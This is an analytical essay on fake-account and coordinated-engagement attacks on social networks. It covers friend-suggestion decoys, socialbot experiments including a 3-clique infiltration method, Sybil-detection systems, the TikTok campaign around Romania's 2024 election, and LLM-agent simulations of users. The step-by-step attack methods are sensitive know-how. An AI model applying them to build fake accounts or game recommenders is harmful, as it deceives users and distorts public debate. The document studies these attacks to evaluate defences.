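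To test properly whether implied acquaintance prompts friend requests, a platform could show one fake profile to two randomly chosen groups, in the same position on the page. One group would see it under "People You May Know" and the other under a neutral heading such as "New members". Exposure would be the same for both, so any difference in friend requests would come from the implied acquaintance. Only the platform could run this test, and it would have to mislead its own users.

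The results are, if anything, evidence that the profile matters more than the pretext, although Irani and colleagues conclude the opposite. All five Facebook profiles had the same pretext, a friend suggestion, but the best received seven times as many requests as the worst. The best Facebook profile did only about four times as well as the best on Friendster, and that gap also reflects every other difference between the two sites.

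If the suggestion works mainly by giving victims an excuse to contact the attacker, Facebook could weaken it by stating why it suggested the profile, for example "This person has your e-mail address". If it works mainly by putting the profile in front of people, a label would do little and Facebook would have to stop showing the profile.

### People who didn't know

The researchers deliberately targeted 250,000 people on Facebook and 42,000 on Friendster, in addition to looking up 500,000 addresses with the first account. Irani and colleagues argue that realistic experiments are the only reliable way to find out how often such attacks succeed. They have a point, since people who know they are in a study of fake friends will be wary of new ones. The researchers removed names and other identifiers before analysing the data, and they ran word counts on the messages without reading them.

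Because the work took place in Europe, the researchers consulted their institution's legal department, which they compare to an American institutional review board. The department judged their precautions appropriate and consistent with European law. The comparison overstates the department's role, because a review board is supposed to weigh the interests of the people being studied, including whether they should have a say, whereas a legal department mainly advises on what the law permits. The paper's discussion of ethics mentions neither consent nor any attempt to tell people afterwards that they had been studied.

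A further problem is that the list of 500,000 addresses came from a "dropzone", where criminals store stolen data, on a machine that attackers had broken into. The owners of those addresses had already been victims once. The researchers hadn't intended Facebook to suggest their account to these people, but they chose to accept the resulting friend requests, which spread the suggestion to people who weren't on the list.

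The harm to any one person was probably small. Some people let a stranger see their profile, and others wrote to a woman who didn't exist. But the researchers decided this on behalf of several hundred thousand people, some of whom recommended the fake account to their friends. The controlled experiment could also have been smaller. With 10,000 targets per profile instead of 50,000, the best and worst profiles would have received about 35 and 5 requests, still a clear difference.

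### Three proposed defences

Irani and colleagues propose three countermeasures but didn't test any of them.

A proposed defense is for platforms to suggest a connection only when there is strong evidence that two people know each other. Knowing somebody's e-mail address would not be enough, and the platform could also check for friends in common. This check would have prevented the first suggestions in both Facebook experiments, since the fake accounts started with no friends. It would help less once an attacker had gained a few friends by other means, because the accidental account went on to spread through shared friends. It would also make the feature less useful to new members, who have no friends on the site yet and may want to find the people in their address book.

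They also suggest looking for accounts that receive friend requests but never send any, since ordinary users do both. This pattern is easy to detect, but an attacker could easily avoid it by sending requests to a few people who accept almost anyone. Some popular people also receive far more requests than they send, so a platform that blocked accounts on this basis alone would wrongly block some of them.

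Finally, Irani and colleagues propose requiring users to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software, before they can accept a suspicious friend request. They admit that this would not fully solve the problem. At the rates they measured, it would hardly slow an attacker down, because even the most successful profile received only 175 requests in a month, or about six a day, which a person could accept by hand.

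### What Facebook has changed

In 2017, a Facebook spokesperson told Gizmodo that more than 100 signals go into friend suggestions and that no single signal would trigger one. If that's right, a lookup alone would no longer trigger a suggestion, and Facebook had adopted something like the first countermeasure. But outsiders can't check the claim, and it doesn't specify how weak the second signal can be. Facebook's help page at the time gave mutual friends as the most common reason for a suggestion and also listed uploaded contacts.

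A year later, Facebook stopped letting people search for others by phone number or e-mail address. In *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*, the company's chief technology officer, Schroepfer (2018), explained that people with lists of numbers and addresses had used the search to scrape the matching public profiles. He thought most Facebook users could have been affected. He also acknowledged that the feature had been useful in Bangladesh, where it made up 7% of all searches and helped people find friends whose names were common or slow to type.

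This change removed one kind of lookup, but not necessarily the one in the controlled experiment, where the researchers used Facebook's tool for importing contacts rather than its search box. Meta's card for the feature still lists contact uploads by the suggested person as a signal. In the attack, the fake account likewise had the target's address and was suggested to the target. Meta's help page *About additional Facebook profiles* also indicates that people can find a profile through contact information if its owner's settings allow it.

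Other signals on the card could work against a decoy account. One is how many of its own friend requests others have accepted, which would be zero for an account that only waits for requests. Another is how many friend requests the account has yet to answer. But the system also considers how often people open a profile when Facebook suggests it, which an attractive photograph presumably increases. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2011 experiment on the current system, so it's uncertain whether these signals would stop such an attack.

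One of the privacy settings on the card lets users receive friend requests only from friends of friends, and Facebook then also suggests them only to friends of friends. This keeps strangers from finding and approaching them, but in reverse social engineering the user sees the suggestion and sends the request. Meta does not describe the setting as changing which profiles Facebook suggests to the user.

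A court order about children has a similar gap. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and Fortune (2024) reported that internal messages and presentations from 2020 and 2021, quoted in the state's complaint, showed that the company knew of the dangers of recommending connections between adults and children. According to *The Lowest Hanging Fruit*, an episode of the podcast Community Standards, the court ordered Meta in August 2026 not to recommend the account of a minor in New Mexico to an adult who isn't connected to them, and to prevent such adults from messaging users there who are under 18. As the podcast describes it, the limit on recommendations covers only children's accounts shown to adults. If Facebook suggested an adult's account to a child and the child sent a friend request, the adult would only have to accept it for the two to be connected.

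## Socialbots: what makes people accept a stranger

An attacker who sends friend requests knows whom he asked and who accepted, so he can calculate an acceptance rate, which Irani and colleagues couldn't do. Two research teams, one in Vancouver and one at Purdue University, measured acceptance rates this way on Facebook around 2011.

These experiments measure how readily people accept strangers, and each accepted request creates more mutual friends that a link recommender can use. The attacks weren't user-mediated, though, because the attackers sent the requests themselves.

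### 102 bots on Facebook

A socialbot is a program that runs an account on a social network and poses as a person. In *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues describe running 102 socialbots on Facebook for eight weeks, 49 with male profiles and 53 with female ones. They created the profiles by hand, then used software to post random quotations as status updates and send the friend requests.

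The bots first sent requests to 5,053 users picked at random, and 976 of them (19.3%) accepted. Users accepted 22.3% of requests from female profiles and 15.9% of those from male profiles. Over the next six weeks, the bots sent requests to 3,517 friends of their new friends, and 1,921 of these (54.6%) accepted. The acceptance rate rose with the number of mutual friends, to as much as 80%. By comparison, at most 0.35% of targets a month contacted a profile that Facebook had suggested.

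Boshmaf and colleagues report a total of 3,055 acceptances from 8,570 requests, or just over a third, but the two phases add up to 2,897 acceptances. The difference may come from the 331 friend requests that other users sent to the bots, and it's too small to affect the overall result.

Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 accounts, apparently only because users had reported them as spam. All 20 had female profiles. In a pilot with less detailed profiles, Facebook had blocked 14 of 15 accounts. More lifelike profiles therefore seem to have protected the bots by giving users less reason to report them.

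### What the bots could see

The researchers also measured how much personal information the new friendships exposed. Before the attack, the bots could see the e-mail addresses of 2.4% of the people who later became their friends, compared with 71.8% afterwards. The share rose from 3.5% to 72.4% for dates of birth and from 0.9% to 21.1% for phone numbers.

People who had never accepted a bot's friend request lost privacy too. The bots' new friends had more than a million friends of their own, and many of these let friends of friends see parts of their profiles. The share of this larger group whose date of birth the bots could see rose from 4.5% to 53.8%, or more than 500,000 additional people. The share whose phone number they could see rose only from 1.0% to 1.5%, but that was about 5,000 additional people, compared with about 600 among the bots' direct friends.

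The university's ethics board approved the experiment, and the researchers deleted the data after analysing it. They didn't use it to defraud anybody, so the only harm they measured was the exposure of the data.

### Does a mutual friend persuade people?

The increase from 19% to 55% looks like the effect of having a friend in common, and Boshmaf and colleagues interpret it that way. They also cite an earlier study in which mutual friends made people about three times as likely to accept a request, which fits their own figures well.

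But the two groups differed in other ways. Everyone in the second group had a friend who had just accepted a stranger, and people who trust strangers may tend to have friends who do too. The second group probably also had more friends than average, because somebody with many friends appears on many friend lists. In the first phase, users with more friends were more likely to accept a bot even though they shared no friends with it. Someone with 1,000 friends is also more likely to share several of them with a bot, so part of the rise towards 80% could be due to people with many friends accepting more requests in general. By the time the bots contacted the second group, they also had real friends and a longer history of posts.

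A fair test would use two identical fake profiles and give only one of them a mutual friend with each target. The Purdue team didn't run this test, but they asked some of the same people twice.

### Asking again with friends in common

Potharaju and colleagues built a system called iFriendU, which sent requests from fake accounts that contained nothing but a random name. It began with 1,577 randomly chosen users. Two weeks later, 742 of them (47%) had accepted, 309 had refused and 526 hadn't answered.

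Surprisingly, the blank profile was accepted more than twice as often as the Vancouver bots, most likely because the two teams chose their targets differently. The Purdue researchers followed friend lists outward from one account, which tends to pick up well-connected people, while the Vancouver researchers drew account numbers at random. The Purdue researchers also waited longer for answers, but this probably explains little of the difference, since most people who accepted in either experiment did so within about three days. Acceptance rates for strangers can therefore differ widely even on one site at about the same time.

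The Purdue team picked 72 of the 309 people who had refused, sent requests to all their friends, and then asked the 72 again. Thirty of them (41.7%) accepted. Since all 72 had already turned down a stranger, this is better evidence that mutual friends matter than the Vancouver comparison. It still isn't conclusive, because the researchers didn't ask a similar group again without first sending requests to their friends, and some people who had refused did accept when the researchers just repeated the request a week later.

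The 3-clique attack extends this approach to close-knit groups, such as the employees of one company. A 3-clique is a set of three users who are all friends with one another. The attacker looks for the member who belongs to the most 3-cliques, then befriends the friends of that person's friends, then the friends, and finally the person. By then, the fake account appears to belong to the group.

The test targeted 150 people who formed 3-cliques with the 72 earlier targets, and 79% accepted. Potharaju and colleagues call this 75% more efficient than the previous attack. That figure doesn't match the rates (79% is 89% more than 41.7%), and the comparison is unfair because the researchers had chosen the 72, unlike the 150, for having refused a request. The 150 were also friends of the 72, so iFriendU had presumably sent them requests two months earlier. The result shows that an attacker can get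 into such groups, but not how much the order of the requests contributed.

The Purdue team recorded only whether each person accepted. Afterwards they closed the fake accounts and sent everybody involved a message explaining the experiment.

### How accepted requests help the recommender

Suppose the fake nurse from the first section targets a hospital with 1,000 staff, each of whom has 50 friends among the others. Each staff member is friends with about one in 20 colleagues, and so shares about one friend with the fake nurse for every 20 staff who accept her request. The operator sends 100 requests in each of three rounds. The first two acceptance rates below are close to those measured in Vancouver, and the third is a guess between 55% and 80%.

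| Round | Acceptance | Friends so far | Average mutual friends with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19 | 1 |
| 2 | 55% | 74 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 70% | 144 | 7.2 |

If acceptance had stayed at 19%, the 300 requests would have brought in only 57 friends. (In a real hospital, friendships cluster by ward, so some colleagues would share dozens of friends with her and others none.)

The operator can now stop sending requests. The other 856 staff share an average of seven friends with the fake nurse, so a recommender that uses mutual friends is likely to suggest her to them. If one of them clicks "add friend" on the suggestion, the attack has become user-mediated.

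Something like this may have happened in Vancouver. The 331 friend requests that the bots received came from friends of their friends. Facebook's suggestions may have prompted some of them, but people could also have found the bots on a friend's list. Only about 0.03% of the roughly one million people who were two steps away from a bot sent a request.

### Why Sybil detection failed

Many methods of finding Sybil accounts, such as the early SybilGuard (2006), rely on the shape of the friendship network. They assume that an attacker's accounts can befriend each other freely but can't befriend many real users, so the network has a real region and a fake region with few ties between them. The software starts at an account known to be real and repeatedly moves to a random friend of the current account for a few steps. These walks rarely cross into the fake region, so the accounts they seldom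 reach are probably fake.

The hospital staff have 50 friends each, or 50,000 entries on their friend lists in total. If 20 fake nurses have one real friend each, a walk has about a 0.04% chance of crossing to them at each step, and about a 0.4% chance over ten steps. If each fake nurse has 144 real friends, the chance rises to over 5% per step and about 43% over ten. The software then reaches the fake nurses about as easily as it reaches the real ones.

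The attacker doesn't have to forge these ties, because willing users supply them. The Vancouver bots had about 30 real friends each, and both teams concluded that the assumption of few ties doesn't hold on Facebook.

### Warning the user

The Purdue team proposed a program called MORPH-x to advise people about friend requests. When a stranger sends Ann a request, the program sends him a question that a real acquaintance could answer, such as where they met. If Ann says that she doesn't know him or that his answer is wrong, the program advises her to refuse. If she is willing to accept him but doesn't fully trust him, it leaves the request pending until her friends' opinions provide enough support.

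A mutual friend counts for more if he is close to both people and they trust each other. Closeness here is the share of a person's friends who are also the other person's friends, and trust runs from −1 to 1. The program calculates

support for the stranger = Σ (Ann's closeness to the friend × her trust in the friend) × (the friend's closeness to the stranger × the friend's trust in the stranger)

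Suppose Bea and Carl are the mutual friends, and Ann's closeness to each is 0.3. Ann trusts Bea completely, so her link to Bea scores 0.3. Bea's closeness to the stranger is 0.2 and her trust in him is 0.5, so that link scores 0.1, and Bea adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the total. Ann distrusts Carl, so her link to him scores −0.3. Carl is as close to the stranger as Bea is and trusts the stranger completely, so that link scores 0.2, and Carl adds −0.3 × 0.2 = −0.06. The total is −0.03, so the request stays pending, although a simple count would show two mutual friends.

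If Ann distrusts Carl and Carl distrusts the stranger, the formula multiplies the two negative values to get +0.06, which oddly adds to the stranger's support.

In simulated 3-clique attacks on 2,100 users, MORPH-x blocked 93% of attempts when 10% of users ran it and 98% when 80% did. In a small study, Potharaju and colleagues also found that people liked the idea of rating their friends, but that doesn't show they would keep their ratings up to date or follow the advice.

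According to *Social network security* (2012), a white paper from the EU-funded research project SysSec, even the most gullible users would eventually learn on their own to recognize a bogus friend request.

### Íntegro: looking for likely victims

If some people will always accept strangers, a platform can try to predict who they are. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) uses the word "victim" for a real user who has befriended a fake account. An attacker can make his own accounts look normal, but he doesn't control how his victims behave, so software that looks for victims is harder to mislead than software that looks for fake accounts.

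Íntegro first estimates each user's probability of being a victim from simple details such as the number of friends and the time since the last profile update. It then gives each friendship a weight:

weight = 2 × (1 − p), but never more than 1

where p is the higher of the two friends' probabilities. A friendship between two people at 0.05 keeps the full weight of 1. If one of them is at 0.95, the weight falls to 0.1. Next, the system gives some known real accounts a supply of "trust", and in each round every account passes its trust to its friends, with less going through ties of low weight. After a few rounds, the system divides each account's trust by the total weight of its ties and ranks the accounts by the result.

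In the paper's example, there are five real accounts and four fakes, and one real account, the victim, has all three ties to the fakes. The weighting reduces the combined weight of these ties from 3 to 0.3. After four rounds, the victim scores 46, the other real accounts between 105 and 117, and the fakes between 3 and 5. The system has to stop early because the fakes catch up after more than 50 rounds.

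A drawback is that the victim gets a low score even though she is a real person, because her low-weight ties also cut her off from her real friends. If the platform treats low-ranked accounts as suspicious, people who accept strangers will come under suspicion sooner than others.

The predictions were only moderately good, with an AUC of 0.70 on Facebook data and 0.76 on data from Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. Íntegro still outperformed SybilRank, an unweighted method that Tuenti already used, when the researchers ran both on the site's daily active users in February 2014. Tuenti's analysts inspected samples of the lowest-ranked accounts and found that about 95% of the bottom 20,000 in Íntegro's ranking were fake, compared with 43% in SybilRank's. Of the accounts that users reported, only 5% were fake.

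Boshmaf and colleagues estimate that analysts could check those 20,000 accounts in about 67 hours and find 19,000 fakes, while finding as many through user reports would take 1,267 hours. SybilRank did worse partly because some fakes had more than 300 friends, while the average user had 254. Each sample contained only 100 accounts, but the gap between 95% and 43% is too large to be due to chance. These figures don't show what share of all the fakes on Tuenti the system found.

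Íntegro has several other limits:

- It works only where friendship is mutual, so it isn't suitable for networks based on follows, such as TikTok.
- The test left out accounts less than 30 days old, because new users have too few friends to rank fairly. The researchers checked 100 new accounts by hand and found six fakes, one of which already had 103 victims.
- An attacker who befriends the accounts from which trust starts can raise his own ranking.
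- The classifier learned from people who had accepted or refused a fake account's request. People who contact a suggested profile themselves may be different, so a platform would have to train it on them as well.

### Judging new accounts by their requests

Facebook has since studied how to catch fake accounts in their first days. Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020), in *Friend or Faux*, tested older network-based methods on new accounts in a country with about a million Facebook users. The best method reached an AUC of 0.77, but it did no better than guessing on accounts that had sent more than 45 requests, mainly because some fake accounts had befriended many people who accept requests from anyone.

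SybilEdge detects new fake accounts by looking at whom they send friend requests to and how those people respond. It gives more weight to people who treat real and fake accounts differently. Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, and a careful user accepts 80% of requests from real people but only 10% of those from fakes. If she refuses a new account, the probability that it is fake rises from 5% to 19%. If a second user like her also refuses, it rises to 52%. An acceptance from someone who accepts everybody provides no information, so an attacker can't make a fake account look real by collecting such friends.

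SybilEdge reached an AUC of 0.91 on accounts that had sent more than 15 requests. But the labels used to test it came from Facebook's existing fake-account classifiers, so any fake account those classifiers missed counted as real.

By the time SybilEdge has enough responses, some people may have accepted the fake. *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (Breuer, Tingley and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, PreAttacK, that uses requests nobody has answered yet. It relies on the fact that new fakes tend to approach people whom other fakes have already approached. One such request is weak evidence, but many can be strong evidence together. If each of 20 requests multiplies the odds that an account is fake by 1.3, together they multiply the odds by 1.3²⁰, or about 190, which raises the probability from 5% to 91%. On Facebook, PreAttacK achieved an AUC of about 0.9 after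 an account had sent and received a total of 20 requests.

Because PreAttacK also considers who sends requests to the new account, it could in principle catch a decoy that only waits for requests. The most successful profile in Irani and colleagues' controlled experiment would have received its first 20 requests in three or four days, while the least successful would have taken more than three weeks. If the attacker hadn't accepted any yet, Facebook could remove the account before it had any friends.

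Breuer and colleagues also report that Facebook disabled 6.1 billion fake accounts in a year, more than twice its number of active users, and stopped the vast majority at registration. Fake accounts had still made up about 4–5% of active users for several years, which is 120 to 150 million accounts on a network of three billion people.

Most of these fakes are probably less persuasive than the researchers' bots. Among new fakes that eventually befriended a real user, the median account sent 16 requests before a real user accepted. If every request had the same chance of success, the acceptance rate would be about 4%, far below the 19% in Vancouver. This estimate is rough. Leaving out the fakes that never succeeded inflates it, but an account may also send many requests before its first target has logged in, which makes the rate look too low.

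The Vancouver bots posted only random quotations. A fake account run by a current language model could write a personal message to each target, and neither the 4% nor the 19% measures how people would respond to such messages.

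## TikTok and Romania's 2024 presidential election

TikTok's For You feed shows people videos from accounts they don't follow, so an attacker can reach them without sending friend requests. The best-known case of someone allegedly exploiting this is the rise of Călin Georgescu, an independent who won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled the election twelve days later.

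The accusation is that organisers covertly coordinated support for Georgescu on TikTok, that this changed what the feed showed, and that the changed feed won him votes. There is good evidence of coordination, some evidence of an effect on the feed and very little about the effect on votes.

### From the first round to the annulment

Georgescu won 22.94% of the vote after declaring a campaign budget of zero. According to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), pollsters had put him below 1% at the start of November, at 6.2% in the middle of the month and at 10.6% on 20 and 21 November.

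The Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result on 2 December. On 4 December, President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes by the intelligence services and the interior ministry. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the court unanimously annulled the whole electoral process. The judges relied on their constitutional power to ensure that the election was correct and lawful (Constitutional Court of Romania, *Press Release, 6 December 2024*, 2024).

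The most complete account of the TikTok campaign comes from VIGINUM, the French government's service against foreign digital interference, which feared that somebody might use the same methods in France. Its report, *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), relies mainly on the declassified Romanian notes, press coverage and TikTok's own statements. VIGINUM itself investigated only the companies that approached influencers, so its agreement with the notes on other points is not independent confirmation.

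### How the campaign allegedly reached the feed

VIGINUM describes a sequence of this kind:

1. Organisers on Telegram and Discord gave supporters ready-made videos, hashtags and advice on avoiding TikTok's moderation.
2. Accounts posted the videos and praised Georgescu in large numbers of comments, often under other candidates' posts.
3. Paid influencers described the "ideal candidate" without naming anyone, and coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name.
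4. TikTok's recommender treated the activity as growing interest and showed related videos to more people, including people who usually watched something else.
5. Some of those people watched, shared and followed, which gave the recommender genuine signals of interest.

The last step would make this a user-mediated attack. The earlier steps resemble data poisoning, except that many of the accounts belonged to real supporters.

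More than 100 influencers, with over 8 million followers between them, took part in the third step. VIGINUM believes they didn't know whom they were helping. They found the work on FameUp, a Romanian marketplace for paid posts, at a rate of about €78 for an account with 20,000 followers. Most didn't label the videos as paid. According to the interior ministry, the campaign's videos and hashtags reached ninth place in TikTok's worldwide trends.

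TikTok's ranking formula isn't public, but a hypothetical rule shows how a few accounts could matter early on. Suppose the feed first shows a video to 1,000 genuine users, then shows it to ten times as many each time at least 8% of viewers react. Only 5% of genuine viewers react to this video, so it would normally stop after the first round. If 33 coordinated accounts also watch and react, the rate reaches 8% and 10,000 more people see the video. Reaching 8% again takes 327 coordinated accounts in that second round, 3,261 in the third, and 32,609 in the fourth, which has a million genuine viewers.

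Under this rule, coordination can't keep an unpopular video spreading for long. If 8% of genuine viewers react to a video, it keeps spreading without coordination once it has its first audience. Coordinated engagement is therefore most useful for content that people would like but might never have come across, which also makes it hard to separate manipulation from real appeal afterwards.

TikTok's real feed ranks videos on more than a reaction rate. Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026) reports that the European Commission, in preliminary findings on a different matter, described a system that relies on signals such as views and likes and prioritizes watch time over a user's request to see less of something. If watch time matters most, a large number of comments would help a video less than people watching it to the end.

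### Who ran the accounts

The clearest evidence of coordination is a Telegram channel called Propagator, which appeared on 15 June 2024 and supplied edited clips with instructions for sharing them. Its owners erased the content on the day of the annulment, but DFRLab, which investigates disinformation, had already archived much of it (*Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement*, 2024).

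The Romanian Intelligence Service counted 1,088 subscribers to the channel on election day and 5,005 a week later, so most joined after the vote. There were other groups, some dating from 2022, but the channel's membership doesn't explain the much larger number of TikTok accounts in the same note.

Several such numbers have circulated, and they refer to different things:

| Accounts | What they did | What is known about them |
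|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Became very active two weeks before the vote | The intelligence service linked them to Georgescu's campaign but found no shared internet addresses |
| 1,183 | Put the same campaign hashtag in every video | TikTok found that 76 existed only to promote him, and attributed most of the others to real volunteers |
| 83 | Left 2,912 comments combining his name with set emojis | Georgescu's official account wrote 23% of the comments |
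| About 27,200 | Posted comments, mainly for the party AUR and less often for Georgescu | TikTok traced them to a seller of fake engagement |

The first and last rows have similar totals, but neither VIGINUM nor the intelligence service says they describe the same network. TikTok's own figure is 27,199 in VIGINUM's report and 27,217 in Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

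VIGINUM argues that separate internet addresses made it impossible to tie the 25,000 accounts to one network. But ordinary supporters would have separate addresses too, so this evidence doesn't distinguish a well-hidden operation from a real movement. The accounts' increased activity before the election is more suspicious, although any candidate's supporters become more active then.

The intelligence service also stressed that 797 of the accounts dated from 2016 and had been almost dormant until 11 November. Critics pointed out that TikTok didn't exist under that name in 2016. According to Lupășteanu (2024), in *PresidentialElections2024/SRI specifications regarding TikTok network*, the service replied that people outside China could already have joined the Chinese version through a virtual private network. A simpler possibility is that the accounts began on Musical.ly, a lip-sync app that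 merged into TikTok in 2018. In either case, they make up only 3% of the 25,000 accounts.

The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) reports TikTok's assessment that the accounts' growth wasn't organic and that they were basically "coordinated volunteers". The note also lists a finding that the campaign didn't use bot farms on the platform. Georgescu also denied using troll farms and credited volunteers, so the two sides agree on more than the public argument suggests. Many real people promoted Georgescu according to a plan. A network of fake accounts also promoted him, though it mainly promoted someone else.

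The claim that a foreign state directed all this is much weaker. In its second note, the Romanian Intelligence Service refers to alleged coordination by a state actor, but doesn't name the state or publish evidence. It also reports more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems, but says it had no clear data on the attacker or on any effect on the election. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025) argues that the declassified documents establish no link between Georgescu's campaign and Russia. That is a fair description of this service's two notes, which mention a network affiliated with the Russian outlet Sputnik but don't connect it to his campaign.

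### Who paid

At least three streams of money appear in the documents, and there is no proof that they had a common source.

The best-documented payments came from Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian businessman who gave money to TikTok users under the name "bogpr". TikTok confirmed that he paid $381,000 to accounts promoting Georgescu in the month before the election. The intelligence service put his donations at more than €1 million, but did not limit that figure to the same month. According to VSquare, an investigative outlet, prosecutors later charged him with 265 counts of voter bribery totalling $879,000. Georgescu faces six charges, none over the TikTok campaign.

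The marketplace FameUp named its clients for the campaign as Progresia and Fundament, two organisations of which VIGINUM found no trace online. In December 2024, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money to the National Liberal Party, which was in government and had its own candidate. The party denied paying to promote Georgescu. If Snoop is right, the people who paid for the videos and the people who filled the comments with Georgescu's name may have had opposite aims, and the commenters benefited from the videos of 100 influencers without paying for them.

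Separately, a South African firm, FA Agency, e-mailed influencers offering €1,000 for a video. The French newspaper Le Monde identified it as a front for a marketing company in the online casino business. VIGINUM found technical links to a Ukrainian advertising agency, but these don't identify the client. One of the agency's directors has publicly supported Ukraine against Russia, which is some evidence against Russian sponsorship, though such companies work for whoever pays. In February 2025, VIGINUM concluded that the sponsor remained unknown.

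### Did the feed change?

Georgescu's followers and views on TikTok tripled between 10 and 24 November, and videos hashtagged with his name were viewed 73.2 million times in seven days. Nearly 9 million people in Romania use TikTok, so this is about eight views per user, although nobody has published how many different people watched or how many of them lived abroad. The coordinated accounts probably contributed few of these views directly. If each of the 25,000 accounts had watched 100 of the videos, they would have accounted for 2.5 million views, or about 3%.

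The recommender may have spread the videos to genuine users, which could explain the other 97%, but the views would also have grown if people had heard about Georgescu from friends or on the news and looked him up.

An experiment by the Romanian outlet Recorder is better evidence of cause and effect. VIGINUM reports that Recorder used a few thousand fake accounts to give a TikTok account a million views and thousands of comments, and that TikTok soon suggested the account to real users. This makes the alleged mechanism plausible, but VIGINUM describes no comparison account posting the same videos without fake engagement, so the size of the effect is unknown.

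Uneven moderation by TikTok is a competing explanation for Georgescu's reach. In both notes, the intelligence service claims that TikTok failed to mark his videos as a candidate's content, and therefore showed them freely while filtering his rivals' posts. If so, he could have gained an advantage even without coordinated accounts. On 20 November, the electoral bureau ordered the removal of his unlabelled material. TikTok reported two days later that it had blocked the posts in Romania, but the intelligence service says people there could still see them on election day.

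TikTok called it "categorically false" that it had treated Georgescu's account differently, and argued that people who post political content are responsible for labelling it. At the European Parliament on 3 December, it also defended its enforcement record. It had removed 66,000 fake accounts and 10 million fake followers before the first round, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation. But InfoRadar (2025), a Romanian defence ministry publication, notes that TikTok removed the largest of six covert networks only in December, after the vote.

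TikTok could largely determine how much the coordinated accounts changed what users saw. Its engineers could take the logs from November 2024, remove those accounts' activity and recalculate which videos users would have seen. The result would be imperfect, since the logs would still include some genuine users' reactions to videos they would otherwise have missed, but it would be far better than inferring the effect from view counts. On 5 December 2024, the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve election-related data (Bâtcă, 2024), so this test may still be possible.

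### Fake trends in Turkey

*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2021) measured a similar effect on Twitter. It studied fake entries in the site's list of trending topics, especially in Turkey. (Astroturfing means making a few people's activity look like a popular movement.) Large groups of accounts tweeted a chosen phrase at almost the same time and deleted the tweets soon afterwards. Twitter's software counted the burst of tweets but didn't account for the deletions, so the phrase could enter the list with hardly any of its tweets still visible.

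The researchers found more than 19,000 fake trends and 108,000 accounts that had taken part in them. Fake trends made up at least 20% of the top ten worldwide trends they examined. Some of the accounts belonged to real people whose logins the attackers had stolen, so a search for newly registered fake accounts would have missed them.

This evidence is much firmer than any for Romania. Twitter's list was public, and the burst and the deletions left a recognisable pattern, so researchers could see which phrases appeared on the list and check what had put them there. TikTok gives every user a different feed, and outsiders can't observe millions of feeds. Even in Turkey, though, a phrase's place on the list shows only that people could see it, not how many paid attention. The hit ratio in the older recommender attacks has the same limitation.

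### Did it change votes?

The Romanian Intelligence Service claims in its first note that the TikTok campaign drove Georgescu's rise and secured his victory in the first round. Its evidence is that his poll numbers rose while the campaign was most active.

The polls are a problem for this argument. Three days before the election, they still put him at 10.6%, less than half of what he got. Either he gained another 12 points in three days or the pollsters were missing many of his supporters. If they missed those supporters in late November, they may have missed them in October too, and his rise may have been less sudden than it looks.

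The campaign could, however, have changed the outcome without accounting for all of Georgescu's 2 million votes. The third-placed candidate had about 19%, so Georgescu would have missed the run-off with roughly four points less, or about 350,000 of the more than 9 million votes cast. Weak evidence that the campaign changed votes is therefore not evidence that it had no effect.

To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know how people intended to vote before they saw the videos, what TikTok showed them and how they voted. Comparing Georgescu's voters with everyone else after the election wouldn't be enough, because people who already liked him would have watched more of his videos. Neither the two intelligence notes nor VIGINUM's report contains a suitable comparison, and VIGINUM concedes that greater visibility online doesn't by itself explain a vote.

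Critics of the annulment therefore have a serious case. The judges cancelled a vote by millions of people without an estimate of how many had been influenced. They also reversed their own decision from four days earlier just before the run-off. OSW (2024), a Polish research institute, reports that commentators disputed whether the reversal was legal. Brussels Signal adds that organising supporters on Telegram is normal in political campaigns. The legal paper *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election* (2025) weighs the court's role as a guardian of elections against the charge of judicial overreach.

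The best defence of the court's ruling is that the judges didn't need to show that the videos had changed votes. According to VIGINUM's summary, they cited breaches of electoral law that had distorted the vote, particularly a lack of transparency about campaign finance. A declared budget of zero is hard to reconcile with Peșchir's payments. A rule on campaign money would also be of little use if a court could enforce it only after proving how each voter decided. Whether these breaches justified cancelling the whole election, instead of fines or prosecutions, is a legal and political judgement that can't be settled with TikTok data.

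### Simulated users under attack

Because there is so little data on how real people respond to coordinated comments, some researchers use simulations. *TrendSim* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2024) simulates users of a social network with 1,000 LLM agents, each given a profile summarised from a real person's posts. An agent reads a trending topic and its comments, forms an impression, and may then like, comment or leave. It also updates two scores between 0 and 1, for its emotional state and its "social confidence", meaning its trust that society is just. Other agents play attackers who post antisocial comments, insults or rumours. The simulation ranks comments by number of likes.

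Across ten topics, the average scores at the end were:

| Attackers among participants | Emotion | Social confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | 0.681 |
| 10% | 0.614 | 0.643 |
| 30% | 0.617 | 0.647 |
| 50% | 0.610 | 0.635 |

Nearly all of the decline came with the first 10% of attackers. If real people reacted the same way, removing half of a large network would achieve very little. On cheerful topics, 10% of attackers lowered the emotion score from 0.886 to 0.812, but on gloomy topics even 50% made almost no difference. Agents interested in social issues were the most affected, and those interested in entertainment the least. Filtering the comments with a language model reduced the harm in most cases.

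These results are useful as hypotheses, but they are much weaker evidence than observations of people. A language model produces the emotion score when asked to play a person reading an unpleasant comment. As a check, other language models rated how well each agent's behaviour matched its profile. The agents scored 0.915, slightly above the 0.904 of a human expert playing the same roles. These scores show that the agents stay in character, but they don't show whether the people behind the profiles would have reacted the same way.

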